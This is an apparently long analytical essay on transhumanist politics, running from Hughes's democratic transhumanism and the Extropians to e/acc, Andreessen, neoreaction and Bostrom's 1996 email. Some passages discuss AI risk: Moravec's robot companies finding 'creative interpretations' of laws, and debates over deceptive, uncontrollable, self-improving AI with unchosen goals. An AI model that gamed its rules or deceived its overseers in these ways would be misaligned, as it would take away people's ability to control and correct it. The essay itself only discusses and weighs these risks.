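### Democratic transhumanism and Bailey's reply

Hughes called his alternative democratic transhumanism. He set it out in an essay, *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002), and then in a book, *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). The essay is dated December 2002, but he must have revised it later because it describes a conference held in 2003. In it, he concedes that comparing real states with imaginary free markets, or real markets with imaginary socialism, settles very little. He therefore tries to persuade libertarian transhumanists from premises they already hold.

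Hughes's first argument concerns catastrophic risk. Most transhumanists accept that an engineered organism or a self-copying machine might escape and cause a catastrophe. A libertarian would usually make the manufacturer liable and let it buy insurance, but no insurer can cover the destruction of the biosphere. Only governments can prevent such accidents, and Hughes reports that even More had begun to support preventive policies. The argument is strong, and libertarians can accept it without giving up libertarianism, since Finney's version already excluded acts that harm others.

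Hughes also wants the state to require proof that an enhancement is safe before anyone uses it. Finney's objection applies here, because the main risk falls on the user. Hughes might reply that nobody can give informed consent to an untested product. That is true of most buyers, but some people would know which trials were missing and want to go ahead anyway. Hughes would stop them for their own protection, or to protect the technology's reputation. He can defend that choice, but it puts a limit on the moral right in point four that the Declaration does not contain.

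He argues for equal access because rich parents could otherwise use the technology to make their children healthier, cleverer and longer-lived than other people's. He grants that libertarians have a good answer to the fear that the state will force enhancements on its citizens, which is to let individuals choose for themselves, but he thinks they have no answer to a widening gap between classes. He would include enhancement and genetic choice in national health insurance and provide a guaranteed income for people who lose their jobs to automation. He also argues that libertarians should want public funding to protect their own freedom, because voters who expect the rich to keep the benefits will try to ban the technology.

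The essay also proposes citizenship for all intelligent beings, whether human, posthuman or animal. Hughes supports extending basic human protections to the great apes. On this view, a person has rights because of her mind, and human DNA is neither necessary nor sufficient. Posthumans would need this principle for their safety. Some libertarians imagined defending themselves with weapons and superior reflexes, but Hughes points out that other people would vastly outnumber them. He thinks they would be safer in a democracy that protects minorities, with allies among gay, transgender and other civil rights campaigners.

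Finally, Hughes accuses libertarian transhumanists of inconsistency because they praise the market for evolving without a planner, yet want to replace natural evolution with design. The charge is valid against anyone who thinks the market is good because it is natural. But someone can accept Hayek's argument about prices without believing that, and still want to redesign the human genome. Hughes is more convincing when he says that markets need laws, courts and police, and are no more natural than parliaments.

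The science journalist Ronald Bailey replied to Hughes in *Trans-Human Expressway*, a review of *Citizen Cyborg* for Reason. He liked the book's account of the technology but called its politics "wrongheaded". He thinks Hughes makes a fetish of democratic decisions. Bailey argues that modern liberal societies began by taking questions about the ultimate meaning of life out of politics. He puts technologies of birth and death in the same private sphere as sex, reading and recreational drugs, where neighbours should have no vote.

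Bailey's best evidence came from the countries that Hughes admired. Germany, Austria and Norway banned the creation of embryonic stem cell lines, and Britain restricted the genetic tests parents use to choose among embryos, while private research of this kind remained legal in the United States. Bailey also reminded Hughes that elected legislatures, not corporations, had ordered the sterilisation of tens of thousands of Americans. He was wrong to claim that Britain and Sweden had outlawed cloning for medical research and stem cell work altogether, since Britain had licensed such cloning in 2004. But the rest of his evidence shows that a generous welfare state may well forbid what transhumanists want.

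That is a problem for Hughes's tactical argument, since public health insurance had not made European voters noticeably more tolerant of embryo research. Bailey's solution, a private sphere, exists only as long as courts and voters uphold it, so its defenders still have to win political arguments. It also fits an adult's changes to her own body better than changes to an embryo, because the future child has to live with the results and can't consent to them.

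Bailey mostly relies on falling prices to give the poor access, and he quotes Hughes conceding that early adoption by the rich is "probably still good for the rest of us in the long term". The two men therefore agreed about the long term but disagreed about whether the state should shorten the wait for access and how far to trust a majority.

### The politics of the members

The association surveyed its members on their politics in 2003 and 2005. Hughes (2006), in *Politics of the WTA*, posted the results to the Extropians' chat list on 14 January 2006, because critics there had been calling the association socialist. He was then its executive director. Adding up his categories gives these totals, which don't sum exactly to 100% because of rounding:

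| Political description | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian, including European liberals | 23% | 22% |
| Socialist, left anarchist or communist | 14% | 17% |
| Progressive, Green, social democrat, US-style liberal or radical | 21% | 21% |
| Moderate | 7% | 8% |
| Conservative, Christian Democrat or far right | 4% | 2% |
| "Upwinger" or advocate of a future system | 8% | 10% |
| Other | 9% | 7% |
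| Not political | 15% | 12% |

The association was more politically mixed than the Extropians' list, where most poll respondents had been libertarians or anarchists. The left made up 35% of members in 2003 and 38% in 2005. Hughes stressed at the time that the left's share was less than 40%, and called the description of the association as socialist "simply incomprehensible".

Six years later he described the same members differently. Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, refers to "the left-leaning majority of transhumanists" and says that the left outnumbered libertarians and conservatives by two to one in his surveys of 2003, 2005 and 2007. But his published figures are 35% against 27% for 2003 and 38% against 24% for 2005. This may be because he stopped counting European liberals as libertarians, which would raise the 2005 ratio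 to slightly more than two to one but would not make the left a majority.

In the association's third survey, released in January 2008, 16% of respondents chose the label "technoprogressive", the newer name for democratic transhumanism. Reynolds (2008), in *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, a critical note for the Center for Genetics and Society, pointed out that some 90% of respondents were male and only 46% believed that humans and posthumans could live together in one society. Reynolds took the second figure to mean that most members foresaw serious conflict. Some of the other 54% may have been unsure, but Hughes's idea of common citizenship had clearly not convinced all members.

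Transhumanists also disagreed about democracy itself. Hughes (2010), in *Problems of Transhumanism*, reports that in surveys in 2005 and 2007 a third of respondents would not affirm that multi-party democracy with civil liberties is the best existing political system. The question allowed for better systems in the future, so respondents could say yes and still hope to improve on parliaments. Hughes blames a distrust of ordinary voters that he finds in several leading transhumanists. He quotes More, who wrote in 2004 that democratic arrangements "have no intrinsic value" and hoped to improve on "monkey politics". A year earlier, More had put democracy in the title of one of his principles, which is consistent with his later view if he valued democracy as a means of protecting freedom. Hughes also quotes the billionaire investor and PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, who wanted "an escape from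 politics in all its forms". But Hughes says that neither man had advocated an enlightened dictator.

### Humanity+ and the change of control

Hughes stepped down as executive director in November 2006. According to *Leadership changes at the WTA* (2006), a friendly blog post, he mainly wanted more time for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He had founded this think tank with Bostrom, and it became the centre of left-wing transhumanism. Giulio Prisco, the association's vice-chair, replaced him, and Hughes stayed on as secretary to the board.

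In the 2012 article, Hughes writes bitterly that libertarians and singularitarians (people who expect the singularity and organise their hopes around it) "launched a campaign to take over" the board in 2009. He says they pushed out the left in favour of allies such as Patri Friedman, a grandson of the economist Milton Friedman and a promoter of self-governing settlements at sea, and that Thiel's donations then helped them dominate the whole movement. Hughes thinks left and libertarian transhumanists had held together until 2008 because both considered the fight over biotechnology as important as the older one over economics, and that the financial crisis ended this truce. The association took the name Humanity+ in the same period.

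The claim of a "takeover" depends on Hughes, who was on the losing side, because no comparably full account from the winning side has surfaced. The association had an elected board, and a campaign for seats on it may have been ordinary politics. If the left was the larger group among the members, its candidates failed either to get their supporters to vote or to persuade them that the election was about left and right.

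Other evidence also complicates his story. The revised Declaration that the Humanity+ board adopted in March 2009 is hardly libertarian, since it asks policymakers to show solidarity with people around the world. Singularitarianism also had support on the left. *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, an article from Hughes's own institute, the IEET, discusses a survey in which 58% of radical leftists supported singularitarianism, compared with 45% of everyone else.

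After 2009 the left organised mostly through the IEET. The share of its surveyed readers who called themselves technoprogressives rose from 46% in 2013 to 54% in 2017. The IEET's website is technoprogressive, so these figures don't measure transhumanist opinion in general. In the 2013 survey, about a third of the technoprogressives belonged to organisations like Humanity+.

### The Transhumanist Party

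Zoltan Istvan, an American journalist and novelist, tried to bring transhumanism into electoral politics. In October 2014 he announced that he would run for president in 2016 for a new Transhumanist Party. He didn't get on the ballot in any state, so supporters had to write in his name. In 2018 he ran for governor of California as a Libertarian and received about 14,000 votes in the primary, or 0.2%. He then entered the 2020 Republican presidential primaries. The party continued without him under Gennady Stolyarov II and claimed 880 members by November 2019, far fewer than the roughly 5,000 the World Transhumanist Association had in 2007.

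The party left the old quarrel unresolved. Its Transhumanist Bill of Rights promises universal health care to all sentient beings, which looks like a victory for Hughes, but the same article adds that universal care "does not necessitate any particular means". When Nevada voted on a measure affecting support for people with disabilities, The Rational Argumentator, Stolyarov's website, explained that the party's platform takes no position on whether government should provide such support. Libertarians and social democrats can thus stay in one party, because they can agree on a claim to health care without agreeing on who must pay for it. However, the claim is of little use to a sick person until somebody has the duty to meet it.

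### Hughes in 2026

Hughes had earlier treated the movement's wealthy libertarians as difficult allies. But *Technoprogressivism as 21st-Century Social Democracy* (Hughes, 2026), a speech given to a London conference in September and published on 4 October, describes the politics of Thiel, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Elon Musk as "technofascism". Hughes traces it to faith in unregulated markets and to neoreaction, an online movement that wants to replace democracy with something like rule by a chief executive. He says these men have now combined these ideas with the authoritarianism and racism of Donald Trump's movement. In his view, they see democracy as an obstacle to their wealth and dream of private states that would govern by surveillance and "robot police".

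This judgement is much harsher than the one Hughes made in 2010, when he called Thiel a consistent critic of all forms of government. Wanting to escape the state is different from wanting to control one, but Hughes connects the two by arguing that the private refuge would itself be an autocracy, with its owner as monarch. That follows if residents have no vote and can't easily leave. It doesn't show that three men with different businesses and opinions share one ideology, and Hughes treats them as a group in the speech without quoting any of them at length.

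Hughes criticises the left in the same speech for its "technophobia". He argues that if progressives offer workers lower consumption while billionaires promise endless energy and very long lives, they give their opponents "an ideological monopoly over hope". He wants the left to bring AI, biotechnology and robotics under democratic control and share the benefits as public goods. He attributes the left's suspicion of technology to the nuclear fears and postmodern theory of the period after the Second World War, but in his 2002 essay he had traced it back to William Morris and the machine-breakers of the early labour movement. Many of the machine-breakers objected less to the machines than to the way employers used them to cut wages, which is close to Hughes's complaint about Silicon Valley.

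## From the Extropians' mailing list to the AI companies

The billionaires whom Hughes attacks did not all get their ideas from the Extropians. Some people in the AI industry took part in the movement through its list, magazine or conferences. Others funded participants or were funded by them. Others only hold similar views, which is much weaker evidence of a connection, because novelists and computer scientists had imagined thinking machines and endless life long before 1988. Even subscribing to the list shows only that someone encountered its ideas, since subscribers spent much of their time disagreeing.

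### Moravec and the retirement of humanity

Hans Moravec, who ran the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, took part in the Extropian movement as directly as any outside scientist. *Extropy* magazine printed his article *Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1993), and the next year he gave the keynote, *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1994), at the first Extropian conference, whose proceedings Max More edited. But he had already developed his ideas elsewhere. He wrote the text of *Pigs in Cyberspace* for a talk to librarians, and a reader posted it on Usenet as *Hans Moravec's Speech* (Asbahr, 1992) before *Extropy* printed it.

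He explained those ideas at length in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994), dated the month after the conference. He started from the retina, the best understood large circuit in the nervous system, and estimated that a computer would need about a billion calculations a second to match it. Scaling up from there, he estimated that matching the whole brain would take ten thousand supercomputers of the day. Since machine calculation had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years, he expected a personal computer to match the brain in less than fifty years. He predicted that robots would advance by roughly a generation per decade, reaching the computing power of a reptile by 2010, a mammal by 2020, a primate by 2030 and a human by 2040.

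Moravec expected robots to take over farming and manufacturing, eliminating wages and leaving only business owners with money to spend. He thought the majority would never tolerate "non-working hereditary capitalists" and would vote to change the system. They could tax the robot companies and pay everyone a pension, gradually lowering the retirement age "towards birth". He called the result the "long, comfortable retirement of the original-model human race".

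This makes his remark to Mark Dery that people would be left behind like a spent rocket stage seem less harsh. In the 1994 account, the people left behind live in comfort on taxes paid by the robots. A compulsory tax that funds a pension for everybody also resembles the guaranteed income that Hughes later proposed, and is hard to reconcile with More's rejection of coercion. Yet *The Extropian Creed*, by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, which describes most Extropians as radical libertarians, calls Moravec a "stalwart and hero" of the movement. Goertzel was thinking mainly of Moravec's harsher remarks.

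The comfortable retirement Moravec imagined for humans depends on slow, forgetful voters staying in control of machines far cleverer than they are. He proposed building the law into the companies' software so that they would not try to cheat, but admitted that they might find "creative interpretations" until people had tuned the rules. AI safety researchers now call this the alignment problem, and many doubt that anyone knows how to solve it. Moravec gave it only a few sentences, and he doesn't seem to have minded much whether humans or robots inherited the Earth. He told the journalist Charles Platt, who interviewed him for *Superhumanism*, that robots would displace humans as the dominant form of life, and asked whether anyone wanted more millennia of the same human soap opera.

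### Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky

(Roughly) Daily's *To be what you want to be* quotes the writer Jules Evans, who describes the Extropians' list as a village of about 100 people and perhaps the greatest concentration of brainpower since ancient Athens. McClellan had counted 500 readers in 1995, and the famous members did not all join at the same time. The conference programmes collected on Extropy Institute's *Support our future* page confirm that three people who later shaped the debate about AI attended the institute's conferences in person.

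Robin Hanson, now an economist at George Mason University, sat on a 1997 panel on whether AI would arrive gradually or through a singularity. Nick Bostrom reported on the World Transhumanist Association in 1999. In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then in his early twenties, joined a panel called "Ensuring Friendly Super-Intelligence", and his Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence helped sponsor the conference.

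Hanson and Yudkowsky were still arguing about the 1997 panel's question in 2008, on a blog they shared. Hanson's *Fund UberTool?* describes an imaginary company that asks for investment because it can improve all its own tools. Better drills would make better lathes, which would make better drills, and the company would soon outgrow the rest of the economy. Hanson accepted that tools help improve one another, but he thought such bursts of mutual improvement usually die down quickly. He counted at most three in human history large enough to matter, and concluded that an investor should want strong evidence that this company had started another. Yudkowsky thought AI was different because a program that rewrites its own code improves the thing making the improvements. If he is right, one project might pull ahead of everyone in weeks and be unable to correct even its first mistake about the machine's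 goals. In Hanson's view, many firms would advance together and there would be time to correct errors.

Bostrom brought the same worry to a much larger audience with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Sam Altman, who would soon co-found OpenAI, recommended it on his blog in early 2015 as the best thing he had seen on the subject. The post documents the book's influence on Altman, though Bostrom wrote the book as a philosopher at Oxford, some fifteen years after his conference appearance.

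### The Singularity Institute and Thiel's money

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build superhuman AI. Its early papers, listed in Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, include *The Plan to Singularity*, and it began a programming language to build the AI with. Over the next few years Yudkowsky concluded that such a machine would probably be lethal unless its makers first solved the problem of its goals, and the institute began working on that problem. It moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, held an annual Singularity Summit from 2006 to 2012, and then took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

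Peter Thiel paid for much of this. In 2007 the institute announced a $400,000 matching challenge. Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* described Thiel as its funder, although the institute's own notice thanked several "matching fund donors". In a conversation with the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), the institute said it had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 in the past year. Thiel had given $250,000 of that, between a third and a half of the total. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, and some research fellows received only room and board.

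These were small sums for Thiel, who had promised $3.5 million to research on ageing in September 2006 and pledged $500,000 to settlements at sea in 2008. His donations to the institute show that he thought it worth supporting, but not that he shared Yudkowsky's fears. He may well have been more attracted by the prospect of the machine.

The money mattered more for the people it brought together. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were starting the AI company DeepMind, spoke at the 2010 summit. According to an account reproduced by LittleSis, an online database of connections among powerful people, Hassabis met Thiel at Yudkowsky's conference and won his backing there. Keach Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, also credits Yudkowsky with inspiring one of DeepMind's founders and helping the company reach Thiel. She treats Thiel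 and Altman's later discussions of DeepMind's progress as part of the origin of OpenAI.

Altman said much the same in February 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had interested many people in general AI, helped DeepMind get funded and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. *Positive visions for AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also reports that Altman traced his own interest in general AI to Yudkowsky. Altman was teasing an opponent, so he may have given Yudkowsky too much credit, but Hagey's account supports the substance of what he wrote.

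The list is thus connected to DeepMind through one former Extropian who organised a conference and one investor who paid for it. This connection does not depend on Hassabis having read Max More. Thiel was also not DeepMind's only funder. LittleSis lists Thiel, Elon Musk and the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn as the company's owners, which must mean former shareholders, since Google bought it in 2014. Tallinn has said that his fund joined only in later rounds and ended up with about 1%. His motive for getting involved is clearer than Thiel's, because he had come to worry about AI through Yudkowsky's writing. In 2021 he led the first large investment in Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude.

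### Kurzweil, Altman and the merge

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the keynote, "The Singularity Is Near", at the last Extropian conference, in 2001, and later used the title for a bestselling book. Reason's *Live from Extro 5* (2001) reported that he told the audience that tiny robots in the brain would expand human intelligence at least a millionfold, and that by 2040 the biological part of a person's thinking would hardly matter. He joined the Singularity Institute's board in 2007. Google hired him in December 2012 to work on machine learning and language.

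Kurzweil's participation is beyond doubt, but it is weak evidence about Google. He was already famous for machines that read printed text aloud and for a 1999 book on intelligent computers. Google had good commercial reasons to hire him, and it would be an exaggeration to call one director of engineering the Extropians' representative there.

Altman was a child in the list's early years and did not belong to it. Apart from Yudkowsky's influence, his link to its members is that his hopes resemble theirs. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, he reports that people in Silicon Valley like to guess the year in which humans and machines will merge, and that most guesses fall between 2025 and 2075. He thinks the merge has already begun, since phones tell people what to do and search engines decide what they think.

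He argues that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will fight, so humans would do better to merge with the machines into "one team". Otherwise people may be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence", a bootloader being the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed. Moravec had described the same two outcomes in 1994, writing that humanity would have either produced a worthy successor or transformed itself into something new.

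But Altman does not share the Extropians' enthusiasm for choice. He says the merge "probably cannot be stopped", complains that social media has made him angrier and less able to concentrate, and ends by asking for worldwide coordination. An Extropian of 1996 would have seen self-transformation as an individual project and worldwide coordination as a threat. Altman's premise is also shaky, because two species that want the same thing can share it or trade for it, and connecting a person's brain to a computer would not by itself give that person and the computer's owner the same interests.

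Altman has kept the idea of a merge. In June 2025 he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", as TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* reported. In January 2026 OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, a company he had helped to found to connect brains with computers. The blog post *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026) argues that Altman cares little about the hardware and wants OpenAI's models to run behind whichever device people end up wearing. That is a guess about his motive, but OpenAI is now funding work on an idea that resembles the transhumanists'.

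On 1 May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted tools to "augment and elevate people", "not entities to replace them". The Nation (2026) contrasted this with his 2017 essay and presented it as a reversal. The statement is less of a reversal than it looks, because Altman had recommended the merge as a way to avoid being replaced. But a reader who took it to mean that people would stay roughly as they are would have been misled.

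### The same list, opposed camps

Speakers at the 2001 conference repeatedly brought up Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy had argued in *Wired* that humanity should "relinquish" robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because they were too dangerous to develop. The Extropy Institute described its conference as part of a "cultural counter-offensive" against such messages, and Yudkowsky's institute helped pay for it. Yudkowsky now wants governments to relinquish superintelligence, and his 2025 book with Nate Soares is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

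His opponents now feel they must answer him. When the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, replied to their critics in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), they addressed the two men's book. They explained that the AI safety community had no single standard argument but did have a central figure.

On 9 January 2026 Yudkowsky met three old friends from the list, Max More, Natasha Vita-More and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, for an online debate. Giulio Prisco, who once led the World Transhumanist Association, wrote in Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) that watching it felt like an "Extropian revival festival". The fullest written account, Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), shows how far apart they had moved.

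Yudkowsky mainly argued that engineers grow today's AI systems through training and cannot read their inner workings, so any superintelligence made this way would have goals nobody chose. He said that giving it many goals would not protect people, because a machine with a thousand goals, none of them favorable to humans, would treat people much as a machine with one such goal would. More asked why several AIs with different training should all turn against people in the same way, and why they wouldn't settle for good-enough results or make trade-offs. Yudkowsky's answer explains why the AIs might be indifferent to humans, but not why they would never be better off bargaining with humans or restraining one another.

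More also argued that a ban would cause deaths, because everyone alive is dying of ageing and an advanced AI might cure it. But a delay would mean the deaths of only those who died waiting, while extinction would kill everyone and prevent future generations from being born. How the two compare depends on the odds of disaster, how long the delay lasts, and whether people not yet born count. More's political objection was that only a worldwide authoritarian regime could really stop AI. Yudkowsky instead proposed a treaty between the United States and China, under which they would bomb the data centres of any country that defected. This plan involves substantial coercion, though not a world government.

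Sandberg took a middle position and relied on layering several imperfect safeguards. He was more worried about misuse, and told the others that he had come close to designing a bioweapon with a language model's help. Vita-More wanted people to give some weight to the machines' preferences.

Yudkowsky himself thought that the four shared values but disagreed about predictions. His remaining hopes are some evidence for this. Although he is the man most often called a doomer, he has kept a large part of the transhumanist programme and rejected one technology in it. He would trust humans with enhanced intelligence more than any AI, since many people start out friendly and one can check whether they stay so. He was also open to mind uploading, which Sandberg favours.

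### More's case against the doomers

More had set out his own position in a 2023 essay that weighed AI's "existential opportunity" against its existential risk. He cited a list of eight conditions for catastrophe, including that the AI is agentic, uncontrollable and deceptive, can improve itself, and has an alien morality. If all eight must hold, their probabilities multiply, so a 50% chance for each gives about a 0.4% chance of catastrophe.

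In *The rise of AI*, David Wood (2023), a British futurist and himself a transhumanist, objected to the arithmetic. He pointed out that AI could go wrong by several separate routes, such as hackers, design flaws or clashes between systems. Each additional route raises the total risk. If four independent routes each have a 5% chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one does is about 19%.

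More admitted in the comments that he had been uneasy about multiplying the probabilities, and he agreed that Wood's method made sense for the full range of AI risks. He defended his list of obstacles only for the scenario in which a runaway superintelligence kills everyone. Even there, multiplying the probabilities is misleading unless each one accounts for the others, because an AI that is deceptive and improves itself is more likely to be uncontrollable.

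He also denied wanting AI whatever the harm. He would hold its makers liable for harm under existing law, with product recalls and insurance. He opposed a central department of AI because regulators tend to serve their own interests or those of the firms they regulate. Wood distinguishes local harm from global ruin. For global ruin, More's plan still doesn't answer Hughes's old objection about engineered organisms, that liability is no use after one.

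More's later essays mostly concern the speed of AI progress. In June 2025 he began a series in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, on "Putting Brakes on the Singularity", arguing that economics and other non-technical obstacles would slow AI's practical effects. He also doubted that a machine as clever as a human would jump straight to superintelligence. In another essay, summarised in Reletter's *Extropic Thoughts* listing, he disputes two precedents for a pause, the wartime fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and the ban on chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. He says both involved small, controllable systems and measurable risks, while AI is diffuse and inherently uncertain. The contrast is fair, but uncertainty about AI's risks is a poor reason to think they are small.

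Max More has become more cautious in his forecasts than friends such as Prisco. In *A conversation with Max More*, Prisco recalls finding the old Extropian timetables unrealistic, but says that recent AI, including its help with mathematical proofs, has made him much more hopeful. More had become less hopeful, and doubted that today's language models would lead to superintelligence or soon cure ageing.

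### Effective accelerationism

In May 2022 an anonymous Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement whose supporters want AI and other technology developed as fast as possible. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* records that many readers had no idea what he was talking about. In December 2023 *Forbes* identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and founded a company called Extropic. Extropic designs chips that use the random motion of electrons to do the sampling many AI programs need, and it hopes these chips will use far less energy than ordinary processors.

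The name of Verdon's company, Extropic, is an adjective the Extropians used, and his principles also resemble theirs. In a statement posted in July 2022, he and a co-author praised markets, expressed distrust of central control and welcomed minds that are not biological. They said that welcoming such minds set them apart from transhumanism, but Max More's 1990 definition of transhumanism already extended beyond human form.

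But More's extropy was a metaphor for things he valued, while Verdon starts from physics. Living things capture energy and disperse it as waste heat when they use it, and he follows a theory that matter tends to organise itself into systems that do this ever better. He concludes that civilisation should grow and consume more energy because the universe tends that way. Taken literally, the accelerationists are proud to produce the entropy that the Extropians were fighting. Verdon's conclusion doesn't follow. A cancer also captures energy well, and a universal tendency may help to predict what will happen without giving anyone a reason to want it.

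Individuals matter less in effective accelerationism than they did in Extropianism. Two of More's seven principles of 1998 were about improving and directing oneself. Verdon's statement concerns civilisation as a whole, and there is little in it about people who prefer to stay unenhanced or who die in badly tested experiments. Still, some old Extropians recognised their own enthusiasm in it. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, Prisco wrote that he more or less agreed with everything Verdon said in a video, and recalled how extropy had set his mind on fire in the 1990s. His welcome suggests that the two movements appeal to the same temperament, but it doesn't show whether Verdon took his ideas from the Extropians.

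Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* places accelerationists very close to effective altruists, whose philanthropic movement has paid for much research on AI risk, because both hope for a vast future among the stars. That is reasonable as a description of their ultimate hopes, but misleading about what they actually fight over, which is whether a government should be able to halt the training of an AI model next year.

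### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen, who co-wrote the first popular web browser and runs one of Silicon Valley's largest investment firms, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He argues that growth comes from technology and markets, repeats Hayek's case against central planning, and holds that more technology can solve any material problem. He says that slowing down AI causes deaths that AI would have prevented, and he calls this a form of murder.

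Much of this resembles the Extropian Principles. In place of footnotes, Andreessen lists some fifty people to read, including Hayek, David Friedman and Julian Simon, who were all on Max More's reading list in the 1990s. The list also includes Kurzweil, Beff Jezos and Jezos's co-author, but not More. The overlap is good evidence that Andreessen and More drew on common sources. It is poor evidence that Andreessen had studied the Extropians, since two libertarians can easily find Hayek and Simon separately. He does acknowledge the influence of effective accelerationism.

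The manifesto also contains little about redesigning the body or abolishing death, the goals that made the Extropians transhumanists, although Andreessen does want machines to augment people's intelligence. He is also less careful than More, listing risk management, tech ethics and the precautionary principle as enemies. More opposed only the last of these, and his proactionary principle is itself a method of managing risk.

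### Neoreaction

The programmer Curtis Yarvin developed neoreaction, which favors rule by executives, on his blog from 2007, and the British philosopher Nick Land gave it its darker vocabulary. At Warwick University in the 1990s, Land had developed an earlier "accelerationism", which the newsletter Ecstatic Integration describes as a nihilist version of Californian Extropianism. According to the newsletter, Land later embraced Yarvin's politics and explored a racist eugenics in space, and accelerationism passed from him to Verdon and Andreessen.

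That chain is partly sound. Andreessen recommends Land by name and borrows his image of technology and capital as a single machine that drives itself. But in the same manifesto Andreessen says he wants liberal democracies to be strong, so he does not borrow Yarvin's politics. The newsletter compares Land with the Extropians.

The strongest personal link to neoreaction is Michael Anissimov, who was the Singularity Institute's media director before he became a prominent neoreactionary writer. Thiel's investment firm also funded Tlon, Yarvin's software company. Neither link means that neoreaction was the policy of the institute or the mailing list. Yudkowsky publicly rejected the association and described his own community as explicitly pro-Enlightenment.

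More's old prediction that people would outgrow democracy is not evidence of a link either, because he expected power to be spread among many agents, while Yarvin wants to concentrate it in a single ruler.

### How typical are these views?

Thiel, Andreessen and Verdon are conspicuous, but they may not be typical of the industry. For *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2019), David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra surveyed more than 600 founders and leaders of technology companies and compared their answers with those of political donors and the general public.

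Like Democrats, the entrepreneurs mostly supported higher taxes on the rich, generous social programmes, liberal positions on social questions, free trade and immigration, but they were much more hostile to business regulation and trade unions. Only a minority wanted a minimal state. The typical founder in the sample therefore agreed with the Extropians about regulation and with Hughes about taxes. The researchers also surveyed Stanford University students to see whether people held such opinions before becoming rich, and found signs of the same leanings among those who studied computer science.

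The answers date from around 2017, and the researchers did not ask about transhumanism. They also gave every founder's answers equal weight, which is the right way to find out what founders think but a poor guide to influence, because the head of a twenty-person firm has far less power than Musk to act on an opinion.

Donations since then are a better measure of influence. Filings with the Federal Election Commission show that Musk spent more than $250 million to help Donald Trump and other Republicans in 2024. Andreessen also backed Trump that year, while other technology billionaires, including Reid Hoffman and Dustin Moskovitz, gave millions to the Democrats. A few large donations can make an industry appear to have moved right when most of its members have not. No later survey on the scale of the 2019 study has settled whether founders in general did.

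By 2026 some donors were choosing candidates based on the old quarrel about AI rather than on party. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund of more than $100 million that supports candidates of both parties who oppose strict regulation of AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports candidates who favour strict regulation.

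## Race, eugenics and the selection of embryos

In January 2023 Nick Bostrom, who by then ran Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, heard that somebody was searching the archive of the Extropians' mailing list for embarrassing material. On 9 January he pre-empted them by publishing the worst message he had written to the list, with an apology.

Critics who call transhumanism racist or eugenic can cite this old email, a neo-Nazi website that joined a transhumanist web ring in 2000, and companies that now sell parents a prediction of each embryo's future intelligence. These are very different kinds of evidence, and a charge supported by one may not be supported by the others.

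### Bostrom's message of 1996

Bostrom wrote the message as a student in London, during a discussion of offensive styles of communication. As an example of blunt speech, he offered a crude sentence claiming that black people are less intelligent than white people. "I like that sentence and think it is true," he wrote, according to Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper. He said he meant a difference in average IQ and did not dislike black people. But he had begun to think most people would hear the sentence as hatred, and he used a racial slur to spell out what they would hear. He was making a tactical point, that others on the list might enjoy this way of talking but it would not win over outsiders.

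In his email, Bostrom attributed the slur to imagined listeners but made the claim about intelligence in his own name. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he is much clearer about the slur than about the claim. He calls the slur "repulsive", says he apologised within 24 hours, and adds that the email "does not accurately represent my views, then or now". That is hard to reconcile with the email itself, in which he said he thought the sentence about intelligence was true. Either he professed a belief he didn't hold, or he is now repudiating only his wording, and he doesn't say which.

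He writes that whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups is outside his expertise and that he would leave the question to others. He does say that unequal access to education, nutrients and basic health care sometimes causes disparities in cognitive capacity. He calls this a "huge moral travesty" and lists charities he has supported that work on such problems.

Some readers objected to the apology as much as to the email. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, under *Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email*, thought Bostrom was mainly doing damage control and heard a "dog-whistle" in the passage on genes. Another commenter could not tell whether Bostrom thought the message was wrong or merely bad publicity. A defender replying to *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's apology* asked whether it was Bostrom's job "to lie about his view of an ambiguous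 evidence base". The defender assumed Bostrom had a view of the evidence, though Bostrom had declined to give one.

Anders Sandberg, his colleague at the institute, argued that "levels of offensiveness change as cultural attitudes change". The Center for Genetics and Society's *End of the Future of Humanity* quotes this alongside a reply in *Jacobin* by Linsey McGoey, who argued that the main problem was the worldview behind the writing style. McGoey's argument is stronger. Manners do change, and that may excuse some of the tone, but the ruder manners of 1996 did not make a claim about black people's intelligence any better supported.

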